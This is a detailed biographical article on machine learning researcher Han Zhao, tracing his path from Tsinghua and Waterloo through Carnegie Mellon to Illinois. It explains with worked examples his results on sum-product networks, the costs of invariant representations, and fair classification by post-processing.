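# Han Zhao: career and research from Tsinghua and Waterloo to the University of Illinois

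## Tsinghua and Waterloo, 2009–2015: first work on probabilistic models

Han Zhao (赵晗) is a machine learning researcher known for proofs of how much worse a model performs when it ignores group membership or differences between datasets. He is an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where he joined the faculty in August 2021. His page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is titled *Han Zhao 0002* and lists seven other researchers with the same name under separate numbers.

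Zhao studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing from August 2009 to July 2013, earning a Bachelor of Engineering. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he spent the summer of 2012 in the Complex Network Lab at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, working under Tijana Milenković, with whom he later published on the alignment of biological networks. He was then an exchange student at the University of Waterloo in Ontario from September 2012 to May 2013. He returned to Waterloo for a Master of Mathematics in computer science, studying there from September 2013 to May 2015. Pascal Poupart advised him during both the exchange year and the master's.

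During his master's, Zhao was also a research intern with Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong from September 2014 to February 2015, advised by Zhengdong Lu and Hang Li. With Lu and Poupart, he wrote a paper on modelling sentences, which he presented at a conference in July 2015. He wrote another paper, on probabilistic clustering, with Poupart and two others.

Tsinghua named him a Distinguished Graduate in 2013, after he received a Google Excellence Scholarship and the university's Liu Jimin Scholarship the year before. At Waterloo he held the David R. Cheriton Graduate Scholarship for both years of the degree. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *Han Zhao* page also lists Waterloo's Alumni Gold Medal, which he won in 2015.

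### Sum-product networks

Zhao's main work at Waterloo concerns two ways of representing a probability distribution. N yes-or-no variables have 2^N combinations of values, too many to list once N passes a few dozen, so a modeller needs a more compact representation. One is the Bayesian network, a directed graph whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows show which variables each one's distribution depends on. The probability of any full combination is the product of the conditional probabilities at all the nodes.

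Exact inference can be slow even when a graph has few links. To find the probability of one variable, an algorithm has to sum over the possible values of the others, and the running time of the standard exact methods grows exponentially with the graph's tree-width, roughly a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. Zhao's master's thesis, *On the Relationship between Sum-Product Networks and Bayesian Networks* (2015), gives the example of an n × n grid of variables with links only between neighbours. Exact inference on this sparse grid takes on the order of 2^n steps.

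In *Sum-Product Networks*, first presented in 2011, Poon and Domingos (2012) proposed learning a model directly in a form that can be used for computation. A sum-product network is a graph of weighted sums and products that represents a probability distribution and can be used to answer many queries exactly in one pass. It is a kind of probabilistic circuit, the general name for computation graphs that encode a distribution and allow exact inference.

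A small example has two variables, X1 and X2, each either 0 or 1. The sum node at the top of the network has two branches, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Each branch leads to a product node, which multiplies a distribution over X1 by a distribution over X2. In the first branch, P(X1=1) is 0.8 and P(X2=1) is 0.3; in the second, they are 0.1 and 0.9.

An upward pass through the network gives the probability that both variables equal 1. The first product is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the second is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the sum node gives 0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.195. For X1 alone, every leaf over X2 takes the value 1, because the probabilities of X2's two values add up to 1. The same upward pass then gives P(X1=1) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. Dividing the results of the two passes gives the conditional probability P(X2=1 given X1=1) = 0.195 / 0.59, or about 0.33. The work for each of these calculations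 is proportional to the number of nodes and edges.

Some graphs of sums and products give wrong answers, but Poon and Domingos proved that two conditions are enough to guarantee correct ones. A network is *complete* if all the children of a sum node cover the same variables, and *consistent* if no variable appears in one child of a product node and negated in another. Most later work replaces consistency with a stricter but simpler condition, *decomposability*, which requires that no two children of a product node share a variable. The example is complete and decomposable.

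Poon and Domingos also pointed out that one can read a sum node as a hidden variable that the calculation has already added up over. In the example, call the hidden variable H. It picks the first branch with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, and the branch then fixes the distributions of X1 and X2. Drawn as a Bayesian network, this is a node H with one arrow to X1 and one to X2, and the following numbers:

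| Value of H | Probability | P(X1=1) given H | P(X2=1) given H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Summing over H gives 0.59 and 0.195 again. The translation is trivial with one sum node, but in 2015 it was an open question how nesting many sum nodes affects the size of the result.

### The conversion theorem

Researchers already knew that Bayesian networks and sum-product networks can both represent any joint distribution over discrete variables. According to Zhao, they commonly believed that for some distributions the smallest Bayesian network is exponentially larger than the smallest sum-product network. Zhao's thesis and a paper of the same title at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *On the Relationship between Sum-Product Networks and Bayesian Networks* (Zhao, Melibari and Poupart, 2015), show that whether this gap exists depends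 on how the Bayesian network stores its conditional distributions.

The main theorem covers any complete and decomposable sum-product network S over yes-or-no variables. An algorithm converts S into a Bayesian network for the same distribution, and both the running time and the size of the result are O(N|S|), meaning at most a constant times N|S|. Here N is the number of observed variables, and |S| is the number of nodes and edges in S. Zhao calls this linear, which is correct when N is fixed. If S is only complete and consistent, the bound rises to O(N|S|²).

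The conversion begins by putting S into what Zhao calls normal form. The weights leaving each sum node must add up to 1, and any sum node that covers a single variable is replaced by a leaf. In the thesis's worked example, the root has weights 10, 6 and 9, and its three branches contribute 2000, 600 and 900 to a total of 3500, so the new weights are 4/7, 6/35 and 9/35. This step takes little work and doesn't change the distribution. A network that is consistent but not decomposable takes much more work. The algorithm has to pull shared variables out of the children of a product node and copy any piece that another part of the graph also uses, and this copying accounts for the squared term.

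Next, the algorithm creates one hidden variable for each sum node and draws an arrow from it to every observed variable below that node. The resulting graph has two layers, with hidden variables above and observed variables below, however deep the original was.

These arrows are why ordinary tables fail. An observed variable deep in the network may sit below many sum nodes and so have many hidden parents, and a table needs a row for every combination of their values, which is 2^k rows for k two-valued parents. Most of those rows repeat each other. Suppose the example had a third variable X3, and the first branch contained another sum node over X2 and X3, with hidden variable G. X2 would then have two parents, H and G, but G would matter only when the value of H selects the first branch. This is context-specific independence, which holds for some values of a variable and not for others, and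 a table cannot use it to leave out the repeated rows.

A decision tree can, because it tests G only after branching on H. But a tree must repeat a subtree wherever it recurs, which can also make it exponentially large. An algebraic decision diagram avoids both problems. It is a graph that tests one variable at each internal node and holds a number at each end point, and different paths may lead to the same node. The thesis compares the three on a function of four yes-or-no variables. The table has 16 rows, the decision tree has 13 nodes, and the diagram has 8.

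The diagrams come almost directly from the sum-product network S. The diagram for an observed variable X starts from the part of S whose nodes cover X. Because S is decomposable, each product node in that part has exactly one child that covers X, so one can delete the product node and connect its parents to that child. The resulting diagram is no larger than S, branches on hidden variables and ends in distributions over X. For N observed variables, the diagrams have a total size of at most N|S|, the weights of the hidden variables add at most |S|, and the arrows add at most 2N|S|, which together give the bound in the theorem.

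A second theorem shows that the conversion can be reversed using variable elimination, a standard inference method for Bayesian networks. The method takes one variable at a time, multiplies all the functions that depend on it, and sums the result over its values. Zhao runs it symbolically, so instead of computing numbers, each multiplication creates a product node and each addition creates a sum node. In the two-variable example, the diagrams for X1 and X2 both begin by testing H. Multiplying them gives one test of H with a product under each branch. Summing out H then replaces the test with a sum node weighted 0.7 and 0.3, which recovers the original network.

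In general, the procedure removes the hidden variables from the bottom of S upwards. It takes O(N|S|) time and recovers S or an equivalent network that is slightly smaller because the procedure merges product nodes directly under one another. Zhao and colleagues therefore also view a sum-product network as a stored record of the sums and products that inference on the matching Bayesian network would carry out.

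### What the theorem settled and what it left open

The belief in an exponential gap was correct for Bayesian networks (BNs) with tables or decision trees but wrong for those with algebraic decision diagrams (ADDs). Zhao concludes that sum-product networks are "no more powerful than BNs with ADD representation". The thesis extends the result to Markov networks, the undirected counterparts of Bayesian networks, again with a polynomial bound on size.

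The Bayesian network's two-layer graph records only which sum nodes lie above which variables. All the nesting that makes the sum-product network compact remains in the diagrams, each of which is a trimmed copy of part of the original network. The theorem is a precise statement about size, but a reader would learn rather little about the distribution from the graph's arrows alone.

The two theorems are also not fully symmetrical. The recovery procedure applies to Bayesian networks that the conversion produced, because their diagrams inherit a common variable order from S. For an arbitrary Bayesian network with tables, the known method of building a sum-product network can still produce one whose size is exponential in the tree-width.

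Zhao's thesis also relates the depth of a sum-product network to the tree-width of the Bayesian network constructed from it. If sums and products alternate and the longest path from the root has length K, then about K/2 sum nodes lie on that path, and the variable at its end has at least that many hidden parents. The tree-width is therefore at least about K/2. Zhao connects this with an earlier proof by Olivier Delalleau and Yoshua Bengio that some distributions need far fewer nodes in a deep sum-product network than in a shallow one. The bound applies only to the Bayesian network that the algorithm builds, and another one for the same distribution might have a lower tree-width. High tree-width does not make inference slow here, because the diagrams exploit the context-specific independence.

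Neither the thesis nor the ICML paper reports experiments. Zhao suggested that programs that learn sum-product networks from data could now also learn Bayesian networks, and that the hidden variables might help people study dependencies among the observed ones. He later worked on learning the weights of sum-product networks as a doctoral student. In 2024 he returned to probabilistic circuits, the wider family that includes sum-product networks, with a paper with Lang Yin on tree-structured circuits. A paper on neural probabilistic circuits followed in 2025.

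Butz, Oliveira and Peharz (2019) challenge the hope that the converted network would be readable, arguing in *Sum-Product Network Decompilation* that one hidden variable per sum node is far too many. They test this on a case where the right answer is known, a hidden Markov model in which a chain of three hidden states produces the observations. Turning the model into a sum-product network and dropping the labels of the hidden states leaves five sum nodes, so the 2015 method returns five hidden variables instead of three. This happens because a single hidden state can appear as several sum nodes, one for each value of the state before it.

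Butz and colleagues instead group sum nodes that lie at the same depth and cover the same variables, and give each group one hidden variable. On this model their algorithm recovers the original structure. They also object that the 2015 conversion does not reverse any general-purpose method for compiling Bayesian networks into sum-product networks, whereas theirs reverses a standard one, apart from some added arrows. But they have to assume that the sum-product network was compiled from a Bayesian network, which may not be true of one learned from data. The 2015 theorem does not require this assumption, and their criticism does not affect its bound on size. The case for the later method is stronger when the aim is to find out what a model's hidden variables mean.

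## Carnegie Mellon, 2015–2020: what invariant representations cost

Zhao began his PhD in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in September 2015 and finished it in August 2020. His adviser was Geoffrey Gordon, who by 2019 also worked at Microsoft Research in Montreal. Gordon chaired the thesis committee, which also included Tommi Jaakkola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Barnabás Póczos.

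Zhao was a software engineering intern at Google the summer before his PhD. In 2016 he interned at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab under Andrew Ng and Adam Coates, and he later published a paper on domain adaptation with Coates. In 2017 he was at Microsoft Research in Redmond, where Ivan Tashev and Shuayb Zarar mentored him. They later co-authored a paper with him on removing noise from speech. He did quantitative research at the investment firm D. E. Shaw in the summer of 2018, and worked part-time at the machine learning company Petuum from January to May 2019. D. E. Shaw hired him as a machine learning researcher in March 2020, five months before he finished his PhD.

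### From sum-product networks to invariant representations

Zhao's thesis, *Towards a Unified Framework for Learning and Reasoning* (2020), has two parts, roughly in reverse order of when he did the work. The second part is about learning the weights of sum-product networks, the models he had converted into Bayesian networks at Waterloo. Choosing one child at every sum node and keeping all the children of every product node gives a tree, and the network's output is the sum of all such trees' contributions. In 2016 Zhao, Poupart and Gordon used this view to write the search for the best-fitting weights as a signomial program, a known type of optimisation problem, and solved it by replacing the objective with a series of easier ones. Zhao also wrote two papers in this period on Bayesian ways of learning the weights, one with Tameem Adel, Gordon and Brandon Amos and one with Gordon alone.

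Adel also co-wrote Zhao's first paper on domain adaptation, published in 2017. Domain adaptation means training a model on labelled data from one distribution, the source, so that it works on data from another, the target. In the version Zhao studied, the target data has no labels. For instance, the source might be labelled handwritten digits and the target unlabelled photographs of house numbers.

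The usual approach was to learn an invariant representation. A representation is the internal encoding of an input that a model computes before it makes a prediction, and it is invariant if its distribution is the same across datasets or groups of people. Researchers commonly learned one by training two networks against each other. One network produced the representation, and the other, called the discriminator, was trained to predict from it which dataset an input came from. The first network was trained to make the discriminator fail, while a classifier was trained on the source labels. Work on fairness used the same method with groups in place of datasets, since a classifier that cannot distinguish two groups should treat them alike.

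A bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues provided theoretical support for this. Apart from finite-sample error, a model's error on the target is at most the sum of its error on the source, a distance between the two input distributions, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the chosen family can achieve on both datasets. Training reduces the first two terms. Practitioners generally hoped the third was small, because nobody can measure it without target labels. Zhao described this research for a February 2020 seminar at Waterloo, *Costs and Benefits of Invariant Representation Learning*, and said it was "not clear what price we have to pay" for invariant representations.

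### A perfectly aligned failure

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues used a counterexample with one input variable, x, to show that the third term can't be ignored. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 3/2. The rule "predict 1 if x lies between −1/2 and 3/2" is right on every point in both datasets.

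Now let the representation z be x + 1 for inputs up to 0 and x − 1 for inputs above 0. Both datasets then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no discriminator can do better than chance. Four points are enough to see the problem:

| Dataset | Input x | True label | Representation z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Source | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Target | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Target | 1.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

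A classifier trained on the source predicts 1 when z is above 1/2. Its source error is zero, but it gets every target point wrong. No other classifier on z does better overall, because the source and target have opposite labels at each value of z, so the two error rates always add up to 1. The lowest achievable combined error was 0 before the transformation and is 1 after it, so the Ben-David bound still holds but no longer guarantees anything.

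The representation here maps −0.25 and 1.75 to the same point, so no later step can tell them apart. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson and colleagues (2019) independently identified the same weakness. They analysed the information that such non-invertible transformations lose and proposed an upper bound on target error that accounts for this loss.

Zhao and colleagues proposed their own upper bound, replacing the third term, the best combined error, with the average disagreement between the two datasets' labelling rules, measured on whichever dataset makes it smaller. This new term is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on the family of classifiers. Calculating it still requires the target labels, so the bound explains when adaptation will work but can't be used to certify that it has worked in a particular case.

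### The lower bound for domain adaptation

The same paper has a more general negative result, which applies to any classifier h on any representation g. Write e_S and e_T for the classifier's error rates on the source and the target. Then

e_S + e_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

provided that d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Here d_Y is the distance between the true label distributions of the two datasets, and d_Z is the distance between the distributions of their representations. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances. To compute one, average the two distributions, take the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another), average the two divergences and take the square root. The result is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

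The proof goes from the true source labels to the true target labels in three steps, passing through the predicted source labels and then the predicted target labels. By the triangle inequality, the lengths of these steps add up to at least the direct distance d_Y. The middle step is at most d_Z, because applying a classifier to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. The first and last steps are at most √e_S and √e_T, the square roots of the source and target error rates. Hence √e_S + √e_T is at least d_Y − d_Z, and the bound follows by algebra.

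For a perfectly invariant representation, d_Z is 0 and the errors must add up to at least half of d_Y². If 60% of source labels and 30% of target labels are positive, d_Y² is about 0.067 and the minimum total error is about 0.033, which is a weak constraint for such a large difference in labels.

The bound also does not explain the counterexample. Half the labels are positive in both of its datasets, so d_Y is 0 and the bound only requires the combined error to be at least 0, while the actual error is 1. Zhao and colleagues point this out. Alignment can therefore fail either because the share of each class differs between datasets or because it matches the wrong classes to each other, and the bound covers only the first case.

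They also trained a standard adversarial network on four transfers between three sets of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN. Target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually declined, even as accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the bound, since the three sets contain the ten digits in different proportions, but mismatched classes could also have caused the decline. A 2020 follow-up gave better evidence by varying the label proportions.

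### The lower bound for fairness

Zhao and Gordon (2019) applied the argument to groups of people in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* and got a simpler and stronger result. They presented the paper at the NeurIPS conference, and a journal version followed in 2022. The result concerns demographic parity, the requirement that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates on two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

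The proof takes three steps:

1. Take one group with base rate p, and let r be the share of the group that receives a positive prediction. False positives raise r above p and false negatives lower it, so r − p equals the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. The error rate e is the sum of those two shares. It follows that e is at least |p − r|.
2. Demographic parity makes r the same for both groups. Calling their base rates p₀ and p₁, the first group's error rate is at least |p₀ − r| and the second's is at least |r − p₁|.
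3. Going from p₀ to p₁ by way of r can't be shorter than going directly. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |p₀ − p₁|.

Suppose the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3, with 100 people in each group. If the classifier makes 40 positive predictions in each group, it misses at least 20 of the 60 actual positives in the first and wrongly marks at least 10 people in the second as positive. The error rates are then at least 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 0.3. With 60 positive predictions in each group, the minimum error rates are 0 and 0.3, which give the same total. With 80, they are 0.2 and 0.5. No choice of this number gives a total below 0.3, so at least one group must have an error rate of 0.15 or more.

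This total weights the groups equally, whatever their size. If the first group makes up 90% of the population, choosing 60 positives per hundred can give an overall error rate of only 0.03, with every mistake falling on the minority. A low overall error rate can therefore hide the loss of accuracy that the theorem describes.

The bound weakens gradually as parity becomes less exact. If the groups' rates of positive predictions differ by 0.1, the minimum total in this example falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for representations that subtracts the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. The same proof applies to two datasets in place of two groups of people. For the perfectly invariant representation in the earlier example, it gives a minimum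 combined error of 0.3, whereas the domain adaptation bound gave 0.033.

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult dataset of records from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, and the base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women. They trained one network normally and others with an adversary that tried to infer gender from the representation. The table shows the results at several adversary weights, next to the theoretical minimum, which is the difference in base rates (0.197) minus the gap in positive predictions.

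| Adversary weight | Gap in positive predictions | Minimum total error | Actual total error | Gap between error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 | 0.112 |

Error rose as parity improved, as expected, but the total was always far above the theorem's minimum. Raising the adversary's weight to 5 removed most of the gap in positive predictions and added only 0.020 to the total error. Raising it to 50 added another 0.065 and barely improved parity. The theorem can't explain this second increase, because the minimum hardly changed. For a classifier that already makes many mistakes, the bound may be a poor guide to how much achieving parity will increase error.

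The last column relates to a more positive theorem in the same paper, which shows that an invariant representation makes the groups' error rates similar if the labels have little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. On Adult, the gap between error rates shrank only slightly, which Zhao and Gordon attribute to noise and to differences between the groups' best rules.

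Both lower bounds are zero when base rates are equal, although errors may still be high for other reasons. The fairness bound is also specific to demographic parity. Equalized odds instead requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A perfect classifier always satisfies it, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the same classifier violates demographic parity by 0.3. The theorem therefore does not limit accuracy for someone who prefers equalized odds.

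### Aligning within each label

Zhao's next two papers kept the adversarial method but changed what it aligns. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, presented at a conference in 2020, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) matched the groups' representations separately for each true label. They used one adversary for people with positive labels and another for those with negative labels. If both alignments are perfect, every classifier on the representation satisfies equalized odds. The classifier's positive prediction rates may then differ between groups by as much as the base rates do, and the lower bound on total error drops to zero.

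With a lower bound of zero, error can be low but isn't guaranteed to be. Zhao and colleagues therefore also changed the classifier's training loss to target the balanced error rate, which is the false positive rate plus the false negative rate. Under equalized odds, the two groups' error rates add up to at most twice this sum, and the gap between them is exactly the difference in base rates times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. For example, with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1, the groups' error rates are 0.14 and 0.17, a gap of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

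On Adult, their method at its strongest setting reduced the gap between men's and women's error rates almost to 0, compared with about 0.12 for the other methods. It also made more errors in total. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult have a positive label, and the balanced loss gives that quarter as much weight as the rest combined.

Zhao was joint first author of *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which applied the same idea to domain adaptation. He and his coauthors extended the 2019 lower bound from two classes to any number, then proposed an assumption called generalized label shift. Under this assumption, the classes may occur in different proportions in the two datasets, but inputs of the same class have the same distribution of representations.

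This suggests weighting each source example by its class's frequency in the target divided by its class's frequency in the source, then aligning the target with the weighted source. The target has no labels, so the method estimates the weights from the classifier's predictions. Suppose half the source labels are positive, the classifier is right 90% of the time on each class, and it labels 26% of the target positive. A true target rate of 20% would produce this, since 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Positive source examples then get a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and negative ones 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. With many classes, the method finds the weights by solving a small optimisation problem. It updates them as training proceeds.

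Tachet des Combes and colleagues built 100 tasks from MNIST and USPS, using random subsets of the digit classes in the source or the target. The weighted method beat the standard adversarial network on all 100, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and the gains tended to grow with the difference between label distributions. They compared the methods at their best test accuracy during training, which helps the standard network because its accuracy declines later. These results are much stronger evidence that label mismatch matters than the 2019 digit curves.

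However, weighting does not fix the one-dimensional counterexample. The source classifier there is perfect and labels half the target positive, so every estimated weight is 1 and the two distributions match exactly, but every target prediction is still wrong. Generalized label shift fails in this case, and there is no general way to detect this without target labels.

### Extensions and other collaborations

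Zhao and his co-authors later extended the trade-off to other problems. With Junjie Hu and Andrej Risteski, he proved an impossibility theorem for universal machine translation through representations that are the same across languages. A paper on fair regression extended the analysis of the loss of accuracy under demographic parity from predicting classes to predicting numbers. A visit to Jaakkola at MIT led to *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020), which treats the limit in information-theoretic terms. With Jianfeng Chi, Yuan Tian and Gordon, he also studied adversarial training to hide private attributes from someone who sees the representation.

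Some of his doctoral work lay outside both parts of the thesis. He wrote several papers on representation learning with Yao-Hung Hubert Tsai and Salakhutdinov. He also wrote one with Yichong Xu, Xiaofei Shi and Nihar Shah on how to stop conference reviewers from helping their own submissions through the scores they give other papers.

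## The Illinois faculty years: students, teaching and fairness by post-processing

Zhao became an adjunct assistant professor of computer science at the University of Illinois in August 2020. He kept his job at D. E. Shaw until August 2021, when he left to start as a tenure-track assistant professor at Illinois. Since then he has also held an affiliated appointment in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering.

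In May 2022 Zhao also took a role at Amazon. He gave his title as Visiting Academic in April 2024, and the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science now lists him as an Amazon Scholar. Makoto Yamada hosted him at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan from May to July 2023, and Zhao's CV lists a second stay in the same months of 2024. From August to December 2024 he was a long-term visitor at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, in a programme on how well models perform on data outside their training sets.

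### Students, collaborators and teaching

Zhao runs the Trustworthy Machine Learning Group at Illinois, which had eight doctoral students in April 2024. Their papers with him in dblp are mainly on these subjects:

| Student | Department | Work with Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Ruicheng Xian | Computer science | Fairness by post-processing; transfer between languages |
| Haoxiang Wang | Electrical and computer engineering (co-adviser Bo Li) | Domain adaptation; tuning language models to human preferences |
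| Yifei He | Computer science | Training one model for several tasks; merging trained models |
| Yuzheng Hu | Computer science | Theory of multi-task learning; influence of training examples |
| Siqi Zeng | Computer science | Representations that reflect a hierarchy of classes |
| Haozhe Si | Electrical and computer engineering | Learning from several data sources; models for geospatial data |
| Seiyun Shin | Electrical and computer engineering (co-adviser Ilan Shomorony) | Efficient computation on sampled data and graphs |
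| Weixin Chen | Computer science | Neural probabilistic circuits |

Meitong Liu joined later. According to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *Meitong Liu* page, Liu is working on further training of language models to improve their calibration, or how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

None of the eight had graduated by April 2024, but several master's students had. Gargi Balasubramaniam went to Google DeepMind, while Yifei He and Haozhe Si stayed with Zhao for their doctorates. Qilong Wu is now a doctoral student of Varun Chandrasekaran at Illinois, according to the Chandrasekaran Group's *People* (2025) page. Zhao also mentored undergraduates at other universities, including Zeng at Carnegie Mellon. Sixian Du went from Peking University to a master's at Stanford, and Peiyuan Liao became chief technology officer of Cyber Manufacture Co.

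Zhao worked with Bo Li, Wang's co-adviser, mostly on problems that continued his own doctoral research. (He also mentored a different Bo Li, an undergraduate from the Harbin Institute of Technology.) One of these problems was gradual domain adaptation, where the data changes in small steps between the source and the target. A model labels each intermediate dataset itself and retrains on those labels before moving to the next. Zhao has worked with Yamada on fast approximations of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and on representations of class hierarchies.

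Huajie Shao and Zhao have written papers on generative models, on recognising new combinations of familiar features and, more recently, on neural probabilistic circuits. Jiaqi Ma wrote a 2024 paper with Zhao and Yuzheng Hu on finding the set of training examples whose removal would change a model most. Tong Zhang has worked with Zhao and Wang on language models since 2023.

Zhao's main courses at Illinois are Trustworthy Machine Learning, Transfer Learning and the department's general machine learning course. He has also taught Foundations of Data Science and a machine learning reading group. The university ranked him as an excellent teacher for three terms between 2021 and 2023.

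### The exact price of demographic parity

Zhao's 2019 fairness bound sets a lower limit on two groups' total error rate, but the lowest error a classifier can reach may be well above that limit. Xian, Lang Yin and Zhao found the exact value of this lowest error in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, presented at ICML in 2023. Their theorem covers any number of groups and classes and allows for labels that no model can predict perfectly. It applies to classifiers that are given each person's group and may make some decisions at random.

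The theorem starts from each person's score, which with two classes is the probability that the true label is positive. If the score is 0.9, a positive prediction is wrong with probability 0.1, the distance from 0.9 to 1, and a negative prediction is wrong with probability 0.9, the distance from 0.9 to 0. Making predictions therefore amounts to moving every score to 0 or 1, and the expected error rate is the average distance moved.

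Demographic parity requires every group to end up with the same share of 1s. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one into the other. Under demographic parity, the lowest possible error is the smallest total Wasserstein distance from the groups' score distributions to one common distribution over 0 and 1, with each group weighted by its share of the population. The common distribution that achieves this minimum is the groups' Wasserstein barycenter, restricted to the values 0 and 1.

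Take two groups of 100 people with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and suppose the scores are as follows:

| Group | People | Score | Best predictions without parity | Best predictions with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0.9 | All positive | All positive |
| First | 50 | 0.3 | All negative | All negative |
| Second | 20 | 0.9 | All positive | All positive |
| Second | 80 | 0.15 | All negative | 30 positive, 50 negative |

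Without parity, the expected number of errors is 20 in the first group and 14 in the second, but half of the first group and only a fifth of the second receive positive predictions. Giving positive predictions to 30 more people in the second group closes the gap. Each change adds 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 expected errors, or 21 in all. Taking 30 positive predictions away from the first group would add 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 each, or 24. No other shared rate of positive predictions adds fewer expected errors than the first option, so the minimum under parity is 20 + 14 + 21 = 55 expected errors among the 200 people.

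The error rates add up to 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55, well above the 0.3 that the 2019 bound gives. Parity accounts for only 0.21 of this, because the other 0.34 is unavoidable even without parity. The two results agree when every score is 0 or 1, because the error from moving a group is then just the change in its share of positives. In noisier problems, the 2019 bound doesn't measure the total error or the part that parity causes.

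The same reasoning works with more classes. A score is then a list of probabilities, one per class, and predicting a class moves the score to a list with 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists is the probability that the prediction is wrong.

### From the theorem to an algorithm

The theorem leads directly to a post-processing algorithm, which changes a trained model's outputs without retraining it:

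1. Train an ordinary model, with no fairness requirement, to produce scores.
2. Collect the scores and group membership of a sample of people. This step doesn't need their true labels.
3. Solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, to find the cheapest way of moving the groups' scores to a common distribution. The user can set a tolerance, α, for the remaining difference between the groups' prediction rates.
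4. Turn the solution into a decision rule for each group. With two classes the rule is a threshold on the score. With more, it adds an offset to each class's score and picks the best class.

In the example, the thresholds are 0.85 for the first group and 0.15 for the second. Eighty people in the second group have a score of exactly 0.15, and only 30 of them should receive a positive prediction. The algorithm breaks such ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores.

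The barycenter idea came from regression, the prediction of numbers. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020), Chzhen, Denis and colleagues showed that the best predictor under demographic parity moves each group's predictions to the barycenter of the groups' distributions, and they proposed computing this predictor by post-processing. Classification must choose from a fixed set of labels rather than output any number, so the 2023 theorem needed a different cost function and a restricted barycenter.

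In a 2023 talk at Purdue University, *Fair and Optimal Prediction via Post-Processing*, Zhao argued that learning the best fair predictor is no harder than learning the best unconstrained one. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) supports a similar conclusion for regression by proving that post-processing can achieve the best possible worst-case error. Practitioners can therefore focus on improving ordinary regression methods and adapt them for fairness afterwards.

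Post-processing also gives the user more control over parity than the adversarial training in Zhao's earlier work. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) reports tests of the 2023 algorithm and competing methods on the Adult dataset, the COMPAS data on reoffending and a law school dataset. In those tests, post-processing let the user set the level of disparity directly.

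### Working without group membership

The 2023 algorithm needs accurate scores and each person's group at prediction time, but a lender, for instance, may not know an applicant's race. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, introduced LinearPost, a method that doesn't need the group at prediction time. They also showed that if group membership is known, inaccurate scores don't affect parity, and they raise the error rate above the fair minimum by at most the average error in the scores, summed over the classes.

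LinearPost trains a second predictor to estimate group membership from the other data. For a person x, it then chooses the label y with the smallest value of

r(x, y) + Σ g(x, k) w(y, k)

where the sum runs over the groups k. Here r is the estimated probability that label y is wrong, g is the estimated probability that the person belongs to group k, and w is an adjustment for that group and label, which comes from a linear program as before. With two classes, the result is a threshold that varies from person to person. If the group thresholds were still 0.85 and 0.15, someone with an 80% chance of belonging to the second group would face a threshold of 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.29.

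The same formula can enforce other criteria. For equalized odds, Xian and Zhao define a group by both the sensitive attribute and the true label, such as women with a positive label. The true label isn't known at prediction time, so the method estimates membership in these groups too.

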